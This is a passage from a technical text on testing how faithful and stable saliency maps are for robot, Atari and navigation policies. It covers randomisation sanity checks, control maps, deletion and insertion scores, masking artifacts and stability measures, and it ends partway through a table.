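Huber and colleagues ran the cascading test on agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared the maps with three measures of similarity. Spearman correlation compares the ranking of the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The third measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which record edge directions in each map. Two maps that differ only in sign show the same pattern, so they also made each comparison with one map inverted and kept the higher similarity.

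Most of the methods passed. Noise Sensitivity was one that had trouble. It blurs a small circle of the image and scores that circle by ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², where π(I) and π(I′) are the agent's outputs for all actions before and after blurring. Scrambling the output layer barely changed its maps, although that layer has the most direct control over which action the agent picks. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues tested two variants of the method. The first replaced the blur with black circles, which made little difference. The second measured only the chosen action, as occlusion does, and its maps depended strongly on the output layer.

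A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the output layer multiplies the last hidden layer by a matrix W, and blurring changes that hidden layer by Δh. The original score is then ½‖WΔh‖². If W has m rows, one for each action, and independent random entries with mean zero and variance σ², the expected score is ½mσ²‖Δh‖². The map then mostly shows how much the blur disturbs the hidden layer, whichever random matrix follows. A trained matrix will give a similar map unless it strongly favours some directions over others. The score for a single action depends on w · Δh, where w is that action's row of W. This product can change sign when w changes, so a new random row reorders the map.

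LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to predict the agent's output from which ones remain visible. It did well on Spearman correlation and SSIM, but the HOG similarity of its maps stayed very high after the agent's weights were scrambled. Huber and colleagues traced this to the borders between superpixels. LIME divides a given image the same way whatever the agent's weights are, so the same hard edges appear in every map even when the scores inside them change. Comparing one score per superpixel instead of every pixel would avoid this false alarm.

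### Maps that fail by construction

The test result is known in advance for π0.5's attention and token-norm baselines, because both come from its vision encoder, which receives the images but neither the instruction nor the action. The encoder passes its output to a language model, which combines it with the instruction, and a further network called the action expert then produces the movements. Scrambling the language model and the action expert makes the robot's movements meaningless but leaves both maps identical, because the encoder's computation does not change.

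The maps also stay the same if the instruction changes from "pick up the cup" to "pick up the plate". Zhang and colleagues chose the last encoder block for its abstract features, which they describe as aligned with the language instruction. The encoder learned from images paired with text, so its features may well match words in general, but they can't reflect an instruction that the encoder never receives. Such a map may still happen to mark the object that the policy uses, if that object also stands out to the encoder, but it could not show that the policy had started using something else.

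Raw attention from later in the network has a milder version of this problem, because scrambling a layer cannot change the attention weights in earlier layers during a single forward pass. Attention times gradient avoids this because the gradient passes back through the later layers. A fair comparison on a VLA should therefore include an attention map taken after the network has combined the images and the instruction, preferably one that also uses gradients.

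### What a pass is worth

Passing the test is necessary for a faithful method but far from sufficient. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that random noise achieves close to the best possible score when SSIM measures the similarity. Two unrelated random maps have no covariance, so their expected SSIM is close to zero. Random maps also score close to zero on the other measures. When Huber and colleagues calibrated their three measures on 100 pairs of random maps, the average similarities were all below 0.04.

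Noisy methods therefore have an unfair advantage, and plain gradients are often noisy. Binder and colleagues hid parts of the image and measured the effect on a classifier. In this test, Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, even though it does badly on parameter randomisation.

They also showed that a faithful map should keep some of its structure after scrambling. If a robot's vision encoder has learned to discard the texture of the wall, no action network can respond to that texture, whether trained or scrambled. A faithful map should give the wall a score near zero in both cases, which makes the two maps more similar. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, also make faithful maps more similar. In one image classifier with them, the outputs before and after scrambling a layer were still clearly correlated, so the maps ought to have been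 similar too. Transformers have skip connections in every block, so this is a concern for VLAs. An evaluator should record how much the policy's output changes at each stage, because an unchanged map is a bad sign only if the output has changed.

The test's result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that when an image shows a single digit on a blank background, even an untrained network has little else to respond to. Maps of the trained and untrained networks may then both mark the digit, and both may be right. On tasks with several objects per image, they found that both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test.

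*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) reports that a flawed implementation may also explain why Guided Backpropagation failed in the original 2018 experiment. In its independent version of the test, a method counts as sensitive to a layer if scrambling that layer brings the SSIM below 0.99. By a score averaged over 900 images, all seven methods tried passed on all five image classifiers. The threshold is very lenient, since people rate images with an SSIM of 0.99 as almost identical. Even so, the encoder maps of π0.5 would fail it for every layer after the encoder, because scrambling those layers would leave the SSIM at exactly 1.

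The test is best used to exclude methods that ignore part of the policy. It should not be used to rank the remaining methods, because a larger change after scrambling may only mean that the map is noisier.

### Control maps

Before trusting any later score, the evaluator should find out what a map with no information about the policy would score. This requires running a few control maps through every test alongside the real methods, as Huber and colleagues did with random maps in their insertion test.

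A random map, redrawn each time, easily passes the parameter randomisation test but has no stability. A constant map, with the same score everywhere, never changes, so it is perfectly stable but fails the test. A real method's high stability score therefore means little if the constant map scores about as well.

A fixed template is a harder baseline to beat. A robot's wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the fingers appear in the same place in every image. A template that always marks those pixels will look sensible in almost any frame and put none of its score on the background. In Zhang and colleagues' jar-closing task, the ISS map for the wrist camera highlighted the gripper fingers and the jar lid. A template could mark the fingers without any information about the policy, so the highlight on the lid is more informative.

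The best template for testing a method is probably the average of that method's own maps over other episodes, computed separately for each camera. If the map for a frame predicts the policy's behaviour no better than this average, the method has shown where things usually are but added nothing about that particular decision. An edge detector is also worth including because, unlike a template, it follows the objects from frame to frame, yet its output does not depend on the policy.

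### Policies with a planted shortcut

A more demanding test uses a policy whose reasons the evaluator already knows. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built *XAI-Units*, a set of these tests for models in general. For tables of numbers, they set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so they know which inputs matter. In one network, certain inputs add the same amount to every output. That amount cancels in the softmax, so a method that explains the prediction should give those inputs no credit. Another network's output depends on an input being zero, so methods that multiply by the input fail on it. The set also includes text with a planted trigger, and images in which certain objects appear more often on certain backgrounds.

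Lee and colleagues argue that training a network on artificial data is not enough, because the network may not learn the rule the designer intended. But nobody can write a VLA's weights by hand, so an evaluator of robot policies has to plant a shortcut in the training data and then check that the policy learned it.

Yona and Greenfeld's design would carry over well to robot policies. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits, then trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit. Each was 99% accurate. For the same image, the correct saliency map marks the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In their examples, both gradient methods they tried marked the right object each time.

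The robot version could use the cup and poster from the invented kitchen. The evaluator trains policy A on demonstrations in which the poster always hangs directly above the cup, and policy B on demonstrations in which it hangs in random places. The evaluator then moves the poster while leaving the cup where it is. If A's gripper follows the poster and B's gripper still goes to the cup, the evaluator knows which object each policy relies on and can compute saliency maps for both policies on the same images.

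Suppose one method puts 40% of its total score on the poster for policy A and 10% for policy B, a difference of 30 percentage points. A template or an edge detector would put the same share on the poster for both policies, perhaps 25%, so its difference is zero. Comparing the two policies therefore removes the part of the score that depends only on the image. A random map could still show a small difference by chance, so the comparison needs many images.

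Moving the objects is essential because policy A might have learned to use the poster and the cup together. A map that marks both would then be correct, but a score that rewarded only the poster would penalise it. Even a method that finds every planted poster could miss a real policy's shortcut. A poster is a single compact object with a clear outline, so methods that hide or blur patches can find it easily, whereas a real shortcut may be the height of the counter or the colour of the light.

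## Measuring faithfulness by removing and restoring inputs

Evaluators compare the saliency methods that pass the parameter randomisation test by hiding parts of the input in order of saliency and recording how the policy's output changes. If a map is faithful, hiding the highest-scoring parts of the input should change the output more than hiding other parts of the same size.

### Deletion, insertion and related scores

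In a deletion test, the evaluator hides the parts of the input one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, and runs the policy after each step. The deletion curve plots the output f against the share of the input that is hidden. If the map is faithful, the curve falls early, so a smaller area under it is better. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the parts in the same order. Its curve should rise early, so a larger area is better. Restoring the highest-scoring quarter of a hidden image gives the same picture as hiding the lowest-scoring three quarters, so insertion mainly tests whether the policy can do without the low-scoring parts.

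Some simpler scores use only the k highest-scoring parts:

COMP = f(x) − f(x without the top k parts)

SUFF = f(x) − f(the top k parts alone)

COMP is comprehensiveness, and higher is better. SUFF is sufficiency, and lower is better, because a small fall means that the top parts are almost enough by themselves. The decision-flip rate is the share of decisions that change when the evaluator hides the top k parts.

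A variant of the invented kitchen shows how to compute them. Suppose a robot can reach left or right, and the four patches of its image show a poster, a cup, a tap and some wall. With every patch hidden, it reaches left with a probability of 0.2. Seeing the poster adds 0.5, seeing the cup adds 0.2, and the other patches add nothing, so the probability for the full image is 0.9. One map ranks the patches in the order poster, cup, tap, wall. Deletion hides them in that order, which gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.34. Insertion reveals the patches in the same order, which gives 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, with an area of 0.76. The table compares this map with one that puts the cup first, using k = 1 for the last three columns.

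| Order of the patches | Deletion area | Insertion area | COMP | SUFF | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster, cup, tap, wall | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Cup, poster, tap, wall | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| Average over random orders | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.525 | One time in four |

The first map scores better on all five measures, but the measures don't always agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This can easily happen with several cameras. Suppose the cup adds 0.6 to the probability if either of two cameras shows it, and the poster adds 0.1. Hiding the cup in one view changes nothing, so COMP is 0 for that view of the cup and 0.1 for the poster. But one view of the cup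 is almost enough by itself, so its SUFF is 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the poster. A map that puts the poster first therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, and one that puts the cup first scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the evaluator has to justify the choice of measure by the explanation's purpose. Comprehensiveness suits an engineer who wants to know what the robot can manage without, and sufficiency suits one who wants to know what is enough for the action.

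These measures use only the order of the saliency scores, but another measure, called infidelity, uses their size. It treats the sum of the hidden parts' scores as a prediction of the fall in f, and averages the squared error over many masks. In the table's example, scores of 0.5 for the poster and 0.2 for the cup predict every fall exactly. Doubling both scores would leave the deletion curve unchanged, but the predicted fall for hiding the poster would be 1.0 instead of 0.5, a squared error of 0.25.

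For a robot arm, f can be the distance between the original action and the new one, computed with the scaling and shared noise draws described earlier. Comprehensiveness is then the distance after hiding the top parts, and sufficiency is the distance after keeping only those parts. A change of route, or of the gripper from open to closed, can count as a decision flip. These measures apply to a single decision, so full rollouts are needed to test whether the robot still completes its task.

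### Subtracting the effect of random masks

Hiding anything can disturb a policy, and hiding more usually disturbs it more. A large fall in f therefore says little until the evaluator knows how far f falls under random masks of the same area. If the map's top parts cover a share q of the input, the corrected score is:

gain(q) = average of f over random masks of area q − f(x with the map's top parts hidden)

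In the kitchen example, hiding a random patch lowers the probability by 0.175 on average. The poster's gain is 0.5 − 0.175 = 0.325, but the cup's is 0.025, so a map that puts the cup first is hardly better than chance at k = 1. Subtracting the random average also removes any disturbance that the masks cause equally everywhere. Suppose a grey patch lowers the probability by a further 0.1 wherever it lies. COMP rises to 0.6 for the poster and 0.3 for the cup, but the random average also rises by 0.1, to 0.275, so both gains stay the same.

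*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) shows why the comparison with random pixel orders matters. On one image classifier, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.486, only slightly better than the 0.498 for random orders. On another, Grad-CAM scored 0.544, slightly worse than the random score of 0.508. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, scored 0.221 on a third model, much better than the random score of 0.480.

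Equal area matters most when a method marks regions only as important or unimportant, because a map that marks half the kitchen will almost certainly include the poster. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), a study of explanations for video classifiers, proves that a larger mask gets a higher insertion area if both masks contain all the evidence the model uses. This result is convenient for the study's own method, which makes small masks and scores below other methods on insertion, but the reasoning is sound.

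Random masks should also be similar in shape to the map's top region. A saliency map often picks out one compact area, while random pixels are scattered over the whole image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that isolated pixels themselves caused part of the fall in the classifier's output. If scattered masks disrupt the output more than compact ones, a good map can look worse than chance.

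Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, took their control masks from the saliency maps of other images, which preserves the typical shapes. They also shifted each mask by 10 to 100 pixels horizontally and vertically, because the main object in a photograph tends to be in the centre. The shift is even more important for a fixed robot camera, because if the cup stands in nearly the same place in every episode, an unshifted mask from another episode will still cover it.

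The correction takes little compute compared with making some of the maps. With 20 steps, testing one map by both deletion and insertion takes 40 runs of the policy. Ten random orders add 200 runs, because a random order is still random in reverse, so the same runs serve both tests. At 0.079 seconds a run, the 240 runs would take π0.5 about 19 seconds per decision. All the methods can share the random runs if the control masks match only in area.

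An evaluator can also estimate the best possible score. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends two reference orders, a random one and the best-scoring one found by search. Common methods can score far below the best order. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) allowed each method about 1,000 passes through a text classifier. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. However, such a search will also exploit any flaw in the test, so its result is best read as a ceiling on the score and not as the true explanation.

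Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area also cancels the random baseline, since a random map has the same expected area on both tests. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared five saliency methods and a random baseline on 100 photographs, using 40 combinations of classifier, patch size and replacement for the hidden pixels. Deletion produced 17 different rankings of the methods, insertion produced 23, and the difference between the two areas produced only seven, which disagreed mainly about the weaker methods. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference as its main score, with two kinds of replacement.

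Subtraction shares a weakness with the simple random correction. If the highest-ranked parts of a map form one compact region and the lowest-ranked parts are scattered over the image, the two curves contain different amounts of disturbance, which do not cancel. Agreement between rankings would not reveal this bias, because all of them could share it.

### Erasing words from a navigation agent's instruction

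The navigation benchmark by Chen and colleagues compared six methods for scoring the words of an instruction, on two agents and two datasets. The agents were Rec-VLN-BERT, a transformer, and EnvDrop, a recurrent network. Instructions average 30 words in one dataset, R2R, and 113 in the other, RxR.

Because the agent may remember erased words, as in the earlier example of the living room, the procedure starts from the beginning of the route:

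1. Run the agent with the full instruction, record its actions, and make the saliency map for step t.
2. Erase the map's top k words and put the agent back at its starting point with its initial internal state.
3. At each step before t, let the agent update its state from the current view and the shortened instruction. Ignore the action it now prefers and move it to the place it originally went.
4. At step t, compare its action and its probabilities with the original ones.

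Because the views stay the same, any difference at step t comes from the missing words. The procedure takes more computation, since testing step t requires t runs of the agent. Testing every step of a six-step route takes 21 runs instead of six.

The test measures everything a word contributes to the decision, including through memory. A gradient method that covers only the current step can therefore score badly even if it correctly describes the word's direct influence. The forced route may also make little sense given the shortened instruction, and the agent's training may not have included such a mismatch. Neither problem arises for a single decision by π0.5 in the set-up described earlier, because that policy receives only the current images and the instruction.

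Chen and colleagues erased as many words as human annotators had marked per step on average, which was four on R2R and 25 or 26 on RxR. They erased words in two ways, by cutting them out or by replacing them with a placeholder token, and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped in buildings the agents had not seen in training.

| Method | Rec-VLN-BERT, R2R | Rec-VLN-BERT, RxR | EnvDrop, R2R | EnvDrop, RxR |
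|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 28.7 | 47.2 | 21.3 | 38.5 |
| Length of the weighted vector | 29.4 | 49.7 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Plain gradient | 36.3 | 54.5 | 25.1 | 48.3 |
| Gradient times input | 35.4 | 46.9 | 47.5 | 76.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 36.0 | 50.1 | 38.6 | 67.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 48.1 | 73.4 | 49.4 | 72.0 |

For Rec-VLN-BERT, Integrated Gradients was the best method. On R2R, erasing its top words changed 48.1% of the agent's decisions, compared with 28.7% for attention weights. It also did best on sufficiency. When the agent received only the top four words, the probability of its original action fell by 21.3 percentage points with Integrated Gradients and by 35.0 with attention.

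For EnvDrop on RxR, the best method depends on the measure. Gradient times input flipped more decisions than Integrated Gradients (76.2% against 72.0%), but Integrated Gradients did better on sufficiency, with a fall of 7.0 points against 9.2. For Rec-VLN-BERT on RxR, gradient times input did no better than attention, so the usual summary that gradients beat attention is a little too simple.

In unseen buildings, as in the familiar ones described earlier, erasing the words that people had marked changed fewer decisions than erasing those chosen by a saliency method. For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues used only steps where the agent was on the annotated route, and erased the same number of words for both. On R2R, erasing the human-chosen words flipped 36.7% of Rec-VLN-BERT's decisions, while erasing the words chosen by Integrated Gradients flipped 49.1%. For EnvDrop, the figures were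 28.3% and 50.2%. A saliency method that matched the human annotations perfectly would therefore have done worse on this test than Integrated Gradients. Keeping only the human-chosen words still preserved about 60% of Rec-VLN-BERT's decisions, so those words were often enough for the agent, although it was also using others.

Comparing flip rates between the datasets is much less reliable, because Chen and colleagues erased about 13% of the words on R2R and 23% on RxR. They attribute the higher flip rates on RxR to this difference. Erasing the words chosen by attention on RxR flipped nearly as many of Rec-VLN-BERT's decisions as erasing those chosen by Integrated Gradients on R2R, although attention is the weaker method on both datasets.

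The benchmark has no row for random erasure, so the table doesn't show whether attention weights are better than chance. If erasing four random words flipped 20% of decisions on R2R, attention would have a gain of 8.7 percentage points over random erasure, and Integrated Gradients 28.1. If it flipped 28%, attention would be barely better than chance. Subtracting this baseline would have put the results on a common scale, but it would not change the order of the methods within each column, because the same number would be subtracted from each.

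Comparing the two agents is also risky because masking tests can give very different scores for models with the same architecture and similar accuracy, according to *Robust Infidelity* (2023). So the similar scores for Integrated Gradients on R2R (48.1% and 49.4%) do not show that it explains the two agents about equally well.

### When the test hides things the way the method does

A saliency method can score well on a test because both hide pixels in the same way. The clearest evidence comes from the Atari benchmark by Huber and colleagues, who ran insertion tests on 1,000 states from each of four games. Starting from a fully hidden screen, they restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. They left out deletion tests because deletion was too similar to how the maps are made. They hid pixels with black in one version of the test and with random noise in the other.

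These are the average insertion areas for Pac-Man, measured on the Q-value of the chosen action:

| Map | Test with black pixels | Test with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Occlusion with black squares was the best method on the black test and worse than a random map on the noise test. Changing the squares to grey reversed the result. The agent, game and measured output were the same throughout, so a reader who saw only one column would misjudge at least one of the maps. Chance is an unlikely explanation. With a standard deviation of 3.2 over 1,000 states, the standard error of the 3.08 is only about 0.1, although the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because states from the same game are not independent.

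A likely reason is that most of the Pac-Man background is black. Covering part of it with a black square changes nothing, so occlusion gives it a score of zero. This is harmless in the black test, because the background is already correct before the test restores anything. In the noise test, the background starts as random pixels that may well disturb the agent, but the test restores them last because of their zero score. Grey squares do change the background, so the map they produce also reflects how much the agent depends on the background being black.

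The same pattern appeared in Frostbite and Space Invaders, where grey squares also raised the noise score and lowered the black one. Breakout was an exception. LIME did best there on most measures, and grey squares did not improve the noise score for Q-values. Blur, which people often choose because it seems more neutral, did not solve the problem. When Huber and colleagues measured the advantage in Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.70 on the black test and −0.74 on the noise test with black circles, and 0.23 and 1.12 with blur. RISE came closest to working on both tests, but its scores were well below those of a matched method. Huber and colleagues had tuned the settings of all these methods on the average of the two tests, which gave them some help.

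The size of the scores is also a reason for caution. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the Q-value of the complete screen, so every curve ends at 1. An average height of about 3 means the agent gave partly restored screens much higher values than the complete one. They had also tried rescaling the curves so that the fully hidden screen scored 0 and the complete screen scored 1, but the standard deviations rose to between 10 and 49, compared with between 1 and 2 for simple division. The hidden screen sometimes had a higher Q-value than the complete one, which turned the curve upside down.

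*Saliency-R1* (2026) uses the same 0-to-1 scale to test maps for a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It measures the log-likelihood of the model's answer after hiding or restoring 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. The scale is reasonable for this test if the blank image makes the answer much less likely. An evaluator should check this for each image before dividing.

These results matter for any comparison that includes ISS, which Zhang and colleagues based on blur. A deletion test that also blurs the hidden regions would favour ISS over gradients and attention, because it would repeat the operation that produced the ISS map. The test would still show that the map predicts the effects of blur, which is useful if blur is the concern. To claim more, the evaluator should also test ISS with replacements other than blur, and preferably build versions of ISS that use those replacements. The evaluator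 should then compare the scores from cases where the method and the test use different replacements.

The navigation benchmark may have a milder form of this bias. Chen and colleagues used an instruction made entirely of padding tokens as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. The scores then add up to the difference between the agent's output for the full instruction and its output for the padding alone. An erasure test measures something close to this difference, which could explain part of the method's lead. Attention weights involve no baseline and don't have this advantage.

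### Why masked inputs mislead

A policy learns from ordinary camera images, and an image with grey squares over half the kitchen is very different from all of them. The policy's response to that image depends partly on how it happens to extrapolate. Hase and colleagues give a simple example with a classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Replacing any word with a placeholder token produces the same input. If the token never appeared in training, the classifier's answer depends largely on its random starting weights and training settings, and so does every explanation based on that answer.

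Hase and colleagues accept the reply that the change in output is real however strange the input looks, because the evaluator did hide something and the policy did respond. They object that people take a saliency map to show what the model has learned from its data, and its response to a strange placeholder doesn't show that. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot's policy depends on the poster can't find out from how the gripper reacts to a grey rectangle.

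High scores can be misleading too. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised maps for insertion and found that black images with no content could still produce high confidence. It also points out that insertion and deletion examine only the output. A model may reach its original answer from the restored pixels through different internal computations from those it used on the complete image.

Researchers have tried several ways of making the masked inputs less strange, and each has its own cost.

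**Blur** keeps the colours and rough layout. Brocki and Chung note that a heavier blur removes more information but looks less natural. They chose a radius at which the classifier's accuracy fell to zero on fully blurred images. The equivalent for a robot would be a blur strong enough that, when it covers the whole image, the action no longer depends on where the cup is. A weaker blur may leave a cup-coloured smudge that the policy can still use to reach for the cup.

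**An average value** takes the least computation. It can be the average colour of the training images or, in a transformer, a mean token, the average of many patches' vectors. This average may not resemble any real patch, since averaging varied vectors tends to shorten them. How well it works depends on how the model was trained. Blücher and colleagues compared two classifiers with the same architecture and found that only one still confidently recognised heavily covered images. That classifier had been trained on images altered in many ways and had apparently learned to ignore plain patches.

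**Dropping tokens** avoids the need to choose replacement pixels, because a transformer can process an image with some of its patches missing. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments, this gave results close to those from realistic inpainting, even in the model's hidden layers. For a VLA, the evaluator should drop the patches before the vision encoder, because the encoder mixes information from other patches into each token.

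Text models differ in how well they tolerate missing words. Hase and colleagues found that hiding words from attention or replacing them with the placeholder token disturbed standard models least. Setting a word's vector to zero was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the placeholder, and cutting words out was sometimes nearly 5 points worse than the best option. Half of the navigation benchmark's average therefore comes from an operation that can be disruptive.

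**Inpainting** fills the removed region with plausible content. Blücher and colleagues found that a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content, preserved a classifier's predictions best when they hid random patches. But the new content can itself affect the policy. If an evaluator hides a cup standing on a saucer, the diffusion model may paint another cup there, and the policy will reach for it. A map that correctly highlighted the original cup then looks wrong. If the model paints a kettle instead, the arm's movement may be a response to the kettle. Averaging over several fillings helps, but each one requires another run of the policy.

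*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* introduced ROAD, which is similar to inpainting but takes less computation. It fills the hidden pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise, because a smooth patch can reveal the outline of the missing object. Shi and colleagues had this problem when they masked objects in robot images. One of their replacements removed colour and texture but could leave a rough silhouette, while filling the area with the background colour weakened the outline. If a policy still reaches for a masked cup whose outline is visible, the test hasn't shown that the policy can manage without seeing the cup.

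ROAR (remove and retrain) makes masked images part of the training data. The evaluator hides the pixels that a saliency method scores highest in every training image, trains a new model on the masked images, and measures its accuracy. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that several saliency methods scored close to random rankings on this test. Using ROAR on robot policies takes a lot of training. Comparing five methods at four masking levels would require 20 newly trained policies, plus more for the random controls.

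ROAR can also be misleading because it tests a retrained policy instead of the original. Suppose a map correctly marks the poster as what the robot uses. If we hide the poster in every demonstration and train a new policy, it will learn to find the cup and succeed just as often, because the information was also available elsewhere. The ROAR score would then suggest that the poster is unimportant, although the original policy depended on it completely.

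Hase and colleagues train a single model on both complete inputs and randomly masked copies, and test explanations of that same model. Across six text datasets, this training lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average and made the models much more robust to missing words. Faithfulness scores changed a lot. On one dataset, the best comprehensiveness found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points, which suggests that the earlier scores had partly measured how easily unfamiliar inputs disrupted the model's predictions. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) likewise found that masked text consistently stayed within the range of inputs familiar to the model only when the model had been fine-tuned with masking.

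Fine-tuning is probably the best option for a team still training its robot policy. It doesn't help someone who has to explain a policy already in use, because it produces a new policy that may rely on different inputs.

### Replacing pixels with adversarial ones

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose adversarial pixels as another replacement. An adversarial image differs only slightly from the original, in ways chosen to make the model fail. To compute one, they run ten rounds, each moving every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the model's error, within a fixed limit. They set the limit so that accuracy falls to about chance when every pixel is adversarial. To hide part of an image, they replace it with the same part of the adversarial version, which leaves no grey patches or obvious outline.

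They compared AIM with setting values to zero and with an extended version of ROAD, which fills gaps by interpolation. The tests covered nine datasets of images, sounds and brain recordings. For each map, they hid up to half of the input, once starting from the most important parts and once from the least important. Their main score is the average gap in accuracy between the two orders, divided by the total loss when everything is hidden. A random map should score zero.

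The choice of replacement often changed which method scored best. For images, Grad-CAM scored best with interpolation and zeros, while a related method, SmoothGrad-CAM++, scored best with AIM, though by only 0.538 to 0.533. The disagreement was much larger for spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound. The plain gradient had the best score with interpolation, 0.657, but scored 0.003 with AIM, about the same as a random map.

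Scoring random maps revealed some of the bias. On spectrograms, they scored 0.088 with interpolation and only 0.001 with AIM. In one set of tests on brain recordings, they scored 0.126 with zeros and 0.003 with AIM. The image results also show why one-sided scores need the random correction. With zeros, Grad-CAM scored 0.762 and random maps 0.763 on a measure that uses only the most-important-first order. On the gap between the two orders, Grad-CAM scored 0.555 and random maps −0.001.

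Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two orders ranked the saliency methods similarly. AIM gave the highest agreement in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of input, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. With zeros, the two rankings were negatively correlated in six of the nine image settings. But interpolation gave higher agreement than AIM for all three classifiers on ImageNet, the largest set of photographs.

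AIM may also have a matched-perturbation problem. If a pixel moves a small step in the direction that increases the error, the error grows by roughly the step size times the absolute value of that pixel's gradient. A map of absolute gradients therefore comes close to predicting what AIM will do. In both sound settings, the method that scored best under AIM was a map of this kind. This can't fully explain AIM's rankings, because the Grad-CAM family scored best on images even though the gradient maps there also used absolute values. Still, it is a reason not to use AIM as the only test when the comparison includes gradient methods.

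Adversarial pixels also don't remove anything. A person can still see the cup clearly, and the test measures how easily small changes to its pixels mislead the model. Saying that the model is sensitive to this region is a weaker claim than saying that it needs the region. To use AIM on a robot arm, an evaluator could search for the small change that moves the action furthest from the original. The published rankings may not carry over, because all the image models in the study were convolutional classifiers, and Hsieh and colleagues list transformers and foundation models among the cases they haven't yet tested.

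## Measuring stability under perturbation

A stability test measures how much a saliency map changes when the input changes slightly. Unlike the deletion and insertion tests, it doesn't check whether the original or the new map predicts what the policy does. The result depends heavily on what the evaluator changes in the input, whether the policy's action changes too, and how the evaluator compares the maps.

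### Repeating the map before perturbing anything

Some saliency methods give a different map each time they run on the same input. ISS does this because it draws new random masks for each map. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured this variation on four tables of data, such as medical records. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 rows, which gave every feature a distribution of scores. They then looked for the largest k for which the distributions of the top k features are clearly separate, so that a reader can trust their order. Their measure of separation runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means one standard deviation apart score 0.55.

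SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, gave almost identical scores on every run for two of the datasets, so its separation was 1 throughout. Separation measures only repeatability, because a method that repeats the same wrong map also scores 1.

For ISS on π0.5, an evaluator could make 20 maps of one frame, each with fresh masks, in less than two minutes and compare every pair. The average similarity is a ceiling for the later tests. If it is 0.80, a similarity of 0.78 after adding camera noise means the noise hardly affected the map. Using the same masks for the clean and noisy frames removes most of the random difference. But it also gives both maps the same sampling errors, which makes them look more alike, so the result with fresh masks is worth reporting as well.

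### Ways to score the change

Let e(x) be the map for input x, and let x′ be a slightly altered input. The local Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, is the largest change in the map per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

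S(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

Lower is better for both the Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, but only the Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the distance between inputs. The delivery robot's brake command, min(x, 1), shows why this matters. Its gradient is 1 when x is below 1 and 0 when x is above 1. The inputs 0.999 and 1.001 are 0.002 apart and their gradient maps differ by 1, so the Lipschitz ratio is 500. The ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach 1 from opposite sides, while max-sensitivity never exceeds 1. Yeh and colleagues point out that the gradients of many common networks have similar jumps, which can make the Lipschitz estimate infinite while max-sensitivity stays finite.

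Both measures depend on the scale of the map. Dividing every saliency score by ten makes the map appear ten times more stable, although its heatmap looks the same, so the evaluator should first rescale all maps to the same length.

Relative stability avoids this problem by using percentage changes. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) combine the percentage changes in each saliency score into one number and divide it by one of three quantities. They take the maximum of this ratio over many small perturbations that leave the predicted class unchanged.

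| Measure | Divides the change in the map by | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | The distance between the inputs | Maps that change gradually |
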